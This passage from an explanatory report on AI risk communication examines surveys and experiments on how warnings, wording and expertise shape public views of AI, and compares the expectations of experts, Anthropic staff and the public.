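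This is evidence against the claim that human-like words inflate readers' ideas of what AI can do, but weaker evidence against the complaint about responsibility. Human-like wording didn't lead readers to blame developers less, but the articles were neutral explanations of a technology rather than accounts of a model that "went rogue", where the choice of grammatical subject matters most. Hou and colleagues also point out that small effects could build up over years of reading.

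Content mattered more than wording. Another 97 of the 815 participants read unedited articles about severe dangers from AI, including a comparison with nuclear weapons. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society much more negatively. The data fit a change in this view about 147,000 times better than no change, a ratio called the Bayes factor. These participants also had less confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37. The result was inconclusive on whether their views about people losing control of AI had changed.

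Some of the fall in confidence in testing could simply reflect a change in the questions. Participants answered different questions about testing before and after, always in the same order, and Hou and colleagues did not compare the change with another group's. The question about AI's effect on society stayed the same, so the change in answers to it is more convincing.

### Who delivers the warning

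Coxon's warning probably got more attention because he had worked at Anthropic, but it is hard to say whether his job also made it more persuasive. A researcher could test this by giving everyone the same text and changing only the author's name and occupation, but the closest studies also change the argument.

The three warnings in Field's experiment came from the textbook author Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote about different subjects in different styles. Even if Russell's readers had changed their minds, the experiment could not have shown whether his reputation or his reasoning was responsible.

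At Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that superintelligence would kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

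The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the participants gave the same answer both times. The median makes the change look larger because participants chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so it could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another.

How much people's estimates changed depended a lot on what they already knew. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. This suggests that a warning has most effect on people who are new to the subject, which would include much of the audience for a television interview. But the study had no control group, the speaker was one of its authors, and some people may have felt they ought to look persuaded.

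### How people simplify what they hear

Outside experiments, where participants read what the researcher gives them, people pick out the parts of a warning that fit what they already think or want. Anthis and colleagues studied this in *Method, Mind, and Morality* by analysing 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. Their software grouped words that appeared in similar contexts. One group from Twitter contained "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". They used such groups as prompts in 57 interviews with 44 people who work with AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023.

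The arguments in the articles, posts and interviews were mostly about three questions: whether AI should follow rules that experts write or learn from data, whether it is a tool or more like a coworker, and whether to slow its development down or speed it up. On the third, participants usually stressed either the benefits or the risks, seldom both. One participant said of alarming words such as "catastrophic": "I switch off completely". When asked who was responsible for harms such as bias, participants most often blamed the data rather than any person or organization.

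Anthis and colleagues think that simplification can make a warning backfire. When a campaigner argues that superintelligence is coming and governments must therefore regulate the industry, an investor may hear only the first part and invest. Their example is Sam Altman, who has written that Yudkowsky, one of the best-known opponents of building superintelligence, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. If this happens often, a survey of average opinion could miss a warning's most important effect, because a few people with money and ambition may respond in the opposite way from everyone else.

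Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that this is an interpretation, and their method can't show that a particular way of describing AI caused anything. They also interviewed professionals found through LinkedIn, not ordinary newspaper readers. Still, if people who work with AI find it hard to keep up (one had trouble "thinking beyond the weekend"), readers with less time and knowledge probably simplify at least as much.

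### August and September 2026

The events of September 2026 look like a natural experiment. In August, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed Americans for a report by Anthropic, and 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026, *The AI expectations gap*). A September survey put the share at 44%, according to NDTV, which gives the sample sizes as 10,980 in August and 7,613 in September.

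Two random samples will differ a little even if nobody has changed their mind. The standard error, which is the typical size of such a difference, is

√(0.39 × 0.61 / 10,980 + 0.44 × 0.56 / 7,613) ≈ 0.0074,

or about 0.74 percentage points. The rise of five points is nearly seven times that. Chance would produce a difference of more than twice the standard error only about one time in 20, and one of nearly seven times almost never.

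The real error is larger, because pollsters give some respondents more weight than others to make the sample resemble the population. The rise before rounding could also be as small as four points. But even if weighting doubled the standard error to about 1.5 points, a four-point rise would be hard to attribute to sampling error.

So the answers very probably changed, but the extinction story may have contributed little to the change. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September, the day Coxon resigned. The poll question was about discoveries, and news that AI had solved a famous mathematical problem is a more obvious reason to expect a Nobel-level discovery than news that a researcher is frightened. Coxon also wrote in the thread that AI would soon be superhuman, which could have contributed. NDTV doesn't give the exact dates of the September survey, so some people may have answered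 before either event.

The share might also have been rising all year. With only two surveys, nobody can tell a sudden jump from a steady climb. Asking respondents which of the two stories they had heard would help a little, but people who follow the news closely would have heard both and probably differ from other people anyway. A better method would be to show one story to half of a new sample and the other story to the rest.

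Even then, the question would not measure fear, because someone can expect AI to win a Nobel Prize and still think it is perfectly safe.

### Polls on extinction

To find out whether people became more worried about extinction, pollsters would have to ask similar groups the same question at different times. Several have reused the Center for AI Safety's sentence about making extinction risk a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in July 2023, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. At Soares's talk, 93% agreed before he began and 96% afterwards. The wording is the same, but voters, students and people who attend a talk about extinction are too different for these results to show a trend.

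A poll that Anthropic commissioned in November and December 2025, with 51,993 American respondents, is a better starting point for tracking people's fears about AI in general. The Decoder reports that the most common fear, at 64%, was that people would lose jobs to AI. Anthropic plans to repeat the poll regularly. With samples that large, even a change of one percentage point should be detectable, but it would reflect everything that happened between polls, including the Hugging Face break-in.

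The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys, one from February and March and one from June and July, that share a core set of questions about AI. Both finished before Coxon resigned, so another round could help show what changed afterwards. But each had only about 1,300 respondents, so a change of less than about four points could easily be due to chance.

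## How far experts and the public are apart

Measuring how far the public is from experts requires asking a sample of each group the same questions. Researchers who have done this found large gaps on some questions and almost none on others, and the results depend heavily on whom they counted as an expert.

### Four comparisons

The best-known comparison is *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, surveyed researchers around the world and compared their answers with existing British polls. Responsible AI UK's list of researchers' worries came from this survey. *The AI expectations gap*, by Sacher and colleagues, compared Anthropic's staff with American adults.

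| Study | When | Public | Experts | Who counted as an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | August–October 2024 | 5,410 US adults | 1,013 | Authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences who lived in the US |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | UK polls from 2023 | 4,260 | People who had posted AI papers online since 2020 |
| Sacher and colleagues | August 2026 | 10,980 US adults | 1,334 | Anthropic staff |

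In a fourth study, Brauner and colleagues had about 1,100 members of the public and 119 experts rate 71 scenarios involving AI. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the experts were generally more optimistic and gave more priority to benefits over hazards. With so few experts and so many scenarios, the overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any one scenario.

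Some of the "experts" in these studies don't research, build or evaluate AI systems. Pew's conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as research, and Anthropic polled every department, which would include its lawyers and recruiters. O’Donovan and colleagues included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. They emailed 99,516 people and analysed answers from about 4% of them. (The paper's response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey.)

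Such details easily get lost. The Seattle television station KIRO 7 reported that Pew had surveyed "nearly 100 experts" who work with, research or produce popular AI models. The real number was ten times as large, and the experts could have included a philosopher who had presented a paper on AI ethics. Pew's results were still in use about 20 months after its survey began. In April 2026, *When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, 2026) summarised them from that year's edition of Stanford's AI Index.

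### Present abilities and the pace of progress

Sacher and colleagues asked both groups when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. The groups largely agreed about what current AI can do. About a quarter of each thought it could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an Italian news report.

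Staff and the public disagreed sharply about what AI would be able to do in the next few years. Nine in ten staff thought AI would be able to do such a study by 2027, compared with 38% of American adults. For a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, the figures were 91% and 39%. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public thought AI would never manage it, compared with at most 2% of staff.

The public's 39% is a share of those who gave an opinion. A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) ("A Study of Differences in Expectations of AI's Progress to 2030"), reports that the public could answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question, and the researchers left them out. Including them lowers the share of the public who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 to 31–34%. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

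Staff expected on average that AI would be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while American workers said 28% of theirs, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. More than half of staff, but only 5% of workers, put the share at 80% or higher.

These gaps are between Anthropic's staff and the public, but Anthropic's staff also differ widely from other experts. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert on the LEAP panel expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time of the forecast. Assisting with work is different from being able to do it, and employers may use AI for much less than it can do. Still, the forecast is not evidence that experts in general share the expectations of Anthropic's staff. O’Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association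 for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

LEAP's own comparison with the public found a smaller difference in the same direction. The public's median date for AI beating the superforecaster benchmark was three years later than the experts'. Todd's comparison of forecasts with events found that the public's forecasts have been less accurate than the experts' so far.

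Yet the American public's beliefs about AI imply that the US economy will grow more than twice as fast in 2030 as it did recently. Sacher and colleagues fed each person's answers into an economic model that Anthropic had published in September. The median growth in US output for 2030 was 5.4% based on the public's answers and 17.1% based on those of Anthropic's staff. Actual growth the year before was 2.2%, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* ("Anthropic Internal Survey"), a Chinese article that relays a Business Insider report. The 2030 figures depend on the model as well as on people's answers, so a headline saying that Anthropic's staff "expect 17% growth" would misdescribe what they were asked.

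### Benefits and jobs

Pew asked a much wider range of questions, and the gap varied a lot from one to the next:

| Opinion | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will have a positive impact on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
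| AI will lead to fewer jobs overall | 64% | 39% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 55% | 57% |
| More worried that regulation will not go far enough than that it will go too far | About 60% | 56% |

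The widest gap in the table is about personal benefit. Pew found that 43% of the public expected AI to harm them personally, compared with 15% of experts, and a third of the public weren't sure either way. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 36% of the British public didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

Experts can be optimistic about AI's benefits and still worry about its dangers. Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists as well as members of the public, according to O'Donovan and colleagues. They classed 40.9% of the scientists as ambivalent, meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Only 20.6% of the scientists were simply positive. A reporter who writes that "experts are optimistic" could therefore be describing many people who are also worried.

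Whether experts or the public expect more job losses depends on the question. The experts Pew surveyed were much less likely than the public to expect fewer jobs overall, but nearly twice as likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers. About three quarters of both groups expected fewer cashiers. The public was more likely to expect losses among musicians, teachers and doctors, though most people in both groups didn't expect them.

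Anthropic's staff, unlike Pew's experts, were gloomier than the public about employment. IT之家 reports that most of the staff expected American unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, while most American workers expected it to be around 8% or lower. The rate was 4.2% at the time. Pew had asked about the number of jobs over 20 years, and its survey was two years earlier, when AI could do much less. The two groups of experts were also very different, so the results don't show that experts as a whole changed their minds.

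Sacher and colleagues found a likely reason why staff expected more unemployment. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong. Staff expected AI to do far more of their work than the other group did. The two groups seem to disagree mostly about what AI will be able to do, rather than about how that will affect workers.

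### Catastrophe and regulation

Comparing experts and the public on catastrophe is harder, because the best-known figures come from differently worded questions. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% gave an answer about existential risk, and another 4% mentioned alignment and control. In a poll of Americans, discussed below, 27% were worried about rogue AI. The researchers were naming their single greatest worry, while the Americans could pick as many as they liked, so the 3% and 27% figures don't show that the public is nine times as worried.

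O'Donovan and colleagues infer from the 3% that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as a potential superintelligence. That goes too far, since a researcher who names misinformation may also worry about extinction. The survey does show that most researchers don't think of existential risk first, which is useful to know when a news story suggests otherwise.

When O'Donovan and colleagues gave researchers a list of possible harms, the top three were the same as in a British public poll: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public ranked worse customer service fourth, while the researchers ranked reduced social interaction fourth.

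Pew's experts and the public were also close on regulation. Most people in both groups lacked confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively (62% of the public and 53% of experts). Similar shares lacked confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly (59% and 55%). The difference was larger between experts at universities, 60% of whom had little or no confidence in companies, and those in private business, at 39%. Academic experts were about as distrustful of companies as the public was, which is evidence against the idea that people distrust AI companies because they don't understand the technology.

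### What Americans fear most

The first round of the Anthropic Public Record surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025. Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms from AI, picked the ones that concerned them personally and rated how worried they were. Job loss came first at 64%, followed by cognitive dependency (people losing the ability to think for themselves) at 56% and misinformation at 52% (Anthropic, 2026). Rogue AI came last at 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*.

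Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried", so these figures show how widespread each fear is, not how strong. The order is still informative, since job loss was the most common fear in every state and among both Democrats and Republicans.

Anyone judging public fears by the news of September 2026 would have guessed a different order. Two days after Coxon's thread, *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described AI as underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory, and the trajectory got most of the attention that week. But earlier counts of news coverage match the public's ranking better. In the 27-country study of articles from 2022 to 2024, economic risks appeared more than three times as often as existential ones. This doesn't prove that newspapers set the public's priorities, since people have their own reasons to worry about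 work.

The Public Record also predates Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face break-in, so rogue AI may have moved up the ranking since. People who rank it last may still doubt that AI can be kept under control, since a person can think that nobody is really in charge of the technology without picturing it destroying civilisation. In a September 2025 podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, discussed surveys in which Americans feared that AI was fundamentally uncontrollable.

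### Does the public know too little?

Many researchers explain the gap by saying that people distrust AI because they don't understand it, an idea social scientists call the deficit model. Modhvadia, of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, disputes it in Communications of the ACM. She says people have nuanced views about what AI might mean for society, and that these don't depend on knowing the technical details.

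The Anthropic surveys partly test whether privileged access to models explains the gap. TecnoAndroid argues that if it did, staff and the public should also disagree about what AI can do now, but they hardly disagree about the hardest tasks. This is good evidence against the idea that Americans expect slow progress because they underrate today's AI.

However, staff could know more about the speed of progress without disagreeing with the public about the present. Staff who have watched several generations of models being built have seen how quickly they improve, while someone who tried a chatbot last month has seen only one stage of that improvement. The public's poor record on recent forecasts fits this explanation. Two groups can also give the same average answer when one of them is mostly guessing.

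The groups also differ on how much time AI saves today. Of Anthropic's staff, 59% said a task suited to AI took them a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work. According to the Korean summary, beliefs about time savings contributed most to the difference in implied economic growth. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups have had different experiences of what AI can do. The staff's experiences may not transfer well to other workplaces, because they have generous budgets for AI tools and often try unreleased models. But Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and a co-author of the study, thinks the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI. If he is right, many other workers will soon have similar experiences.

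### Use, exposure and income

Experience with AI may explain part of the gap, since people who use it a lot think more like Anthropic's staff than people who have never used it. TecnoAndroid reports that 28% of Americans who had never used AI thought it would be able to do at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030, compared with 56% of regular users at work and 96% of Anthropic's staff.

Comparing Anthropic's staff with people in similar occupations leaves an even larger gap. American workers in computing, engineering and science thought AI would be able to do 33% of their work by 2030, and the regular AI users among them said 40%. The average was 28% for all American workers and 75% for Anthropic's staff, so technical work and regular use together account for 12 of the 47 percentage points between them, or about a quarter. Even that may overstate their effect, because people who already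 expect a lot from AI are probably more likely to try it.

The evidence on fear of job loss is similar. In the Public Record, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who never used it. Anthropic suggests that hands-on experience may reveal AI's limits or help people adapt. But people may also avoid AI because they dislike what it could do to their jobs, and a single survey can't show which came first. Fear of cognitive dependency clearly doesn't just reflect experience. About a fifth of those who worried about it said they would feel significant disruption if AI disappeared tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry.

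Greater exposure to AI seems to increase fear, at least among people who already use it. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) reports that Claude users in more exposed occupations were more concerned about losing work to AI, as were those whose work it had sped up the most. In the Public Record, people with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten percentage points more likely to worry about job loss than people who had at most finished high school, which counts against the view that the fear comes from a lack of education.

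The New Indian Express' *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most* reports a contrasting result from a different survey of about 9,700 Claude users. People who delegated more work to Claude were more optimistic about their pay and job security. Perhaps people who decide what to delegate see it as an advantage, while those whose jobs consist of the delegated tasks see it as a threat. Early-career workers, who seldom get to make that decision, were more concerned about losing their jobs.

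Experts' jobs may be more or less exposed to AI than other people's, but that alone can't explain why experts worry less about job loss. In Pew's survey, about half or more of both experts and the public expected fewer jobs for software engineers, an occupation close to many of the experts' own. Yet only 25% of the experts were highly concerned about job loss, compared with 56% of the public. Experts may feel they could find other work. At Anthropic, 95% of staff expected the company to have more employees within a year, even though they thought AI would soon be able to do most of their work. High pay probably also makes experts less worried, but to measure its effect, researchers would have to compare them with other people who earn about as much.

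### Values, selection and money

Some of the gap is about what people want, which technical knowledge would not settle. In the Public Record, 75% of Americans rated AI at least as good as people at research. Yet nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own jobs, even for the tasks at which they rated AI most capable. Pew found that 57% of the public was highly concerned about AI reducing connection between people, compared with 37% of experts.

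In Pew's survey, 63% of the male experts and 36% of the female experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the country. The overall figure of 56% implies that about three quarters of the experts were men. If half had been women, about 50% of the experts would have been positive, and the gap with the public would have been 33 percentage points instead of 39. The shortage of women therefore accounts for about a sixth of the gap. Female experts were still three times as likely to be positive as women in the general public, 12% of whom were.

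Selection into the field could explain much of the remaining gap. People excited by a technology are more likely to spend a career on it, so AI researchers might have been more optimistic than other people before they began studying AI. None of the four comparisons can separate this from the effect of learning about AI, because they all used responses from people already in the field. A better study would survey students before they chose a subject and again years later. If future AI researchers were already unusually hopeful at 18, selection would be the better explanation.

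Commercial interest is easiest to see in Pew's question about trusting companies, where industry experts differed so much from academics. Even there, people inside companies might trust them more because they know them better. TecnoAndroid points out that Anthropic sells Claude in a market where a company's value depends largely on what people expect from AI, which gives its staff a reason to expect a lot. But a forecast of unemployment above 12% is awkward for a company to publish about its own technology. Industry employees on the LEAP panel also gave much the same answers as other experts. Financial interest may well affect the forecasts of Anthropic's staff, but it probably isn't the main reason experts in general are more hopeful than the public.

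### The missing commentators

None of the four comparisons sampled journalists, columnists or podcast hosts as a group, so they can show how far experts are from the public, but not how far either group is from the people who relay claims between them.

A survey of commentators would be difficult to design. No register exists of people who interpret AI for a general audience, and some of the best known, such as Gary Marcus, would qualify for both the commentator and expert samples. Reporters at newspapers that expect them to keep their opinions private might also refuse to take part. These problems can be overcome, though. O'Donovan and colleagues had no list of AI researchers either, so they collected 165,226 names from the author lines of papers. Researchers could find commentators the same way, using bylines and podcast feeds.

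For now, claims about what commentators believe have to rely on indirect evidence. Content analysis measures what appears in articles, which may differ from what their writers believe. A reporter can cover a warning about extinction for a week and think it is nonsense. The study of Lex Fridman's podcast compared the arguments of his guests, many of whom were technical experts. A few commentators, including Dwarkesh Patel, publish dated forecasts that anyone can check, but those willing to do so are probably unusual.

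The lack of a survey of commentators matters because each side in the argument about coverage generalizes about them, as either credulous about AI or blind to its progress. LEAP would be a good place to test these generalizations, because it already asks experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions and could add a few hundred journalists and podcast hosts.
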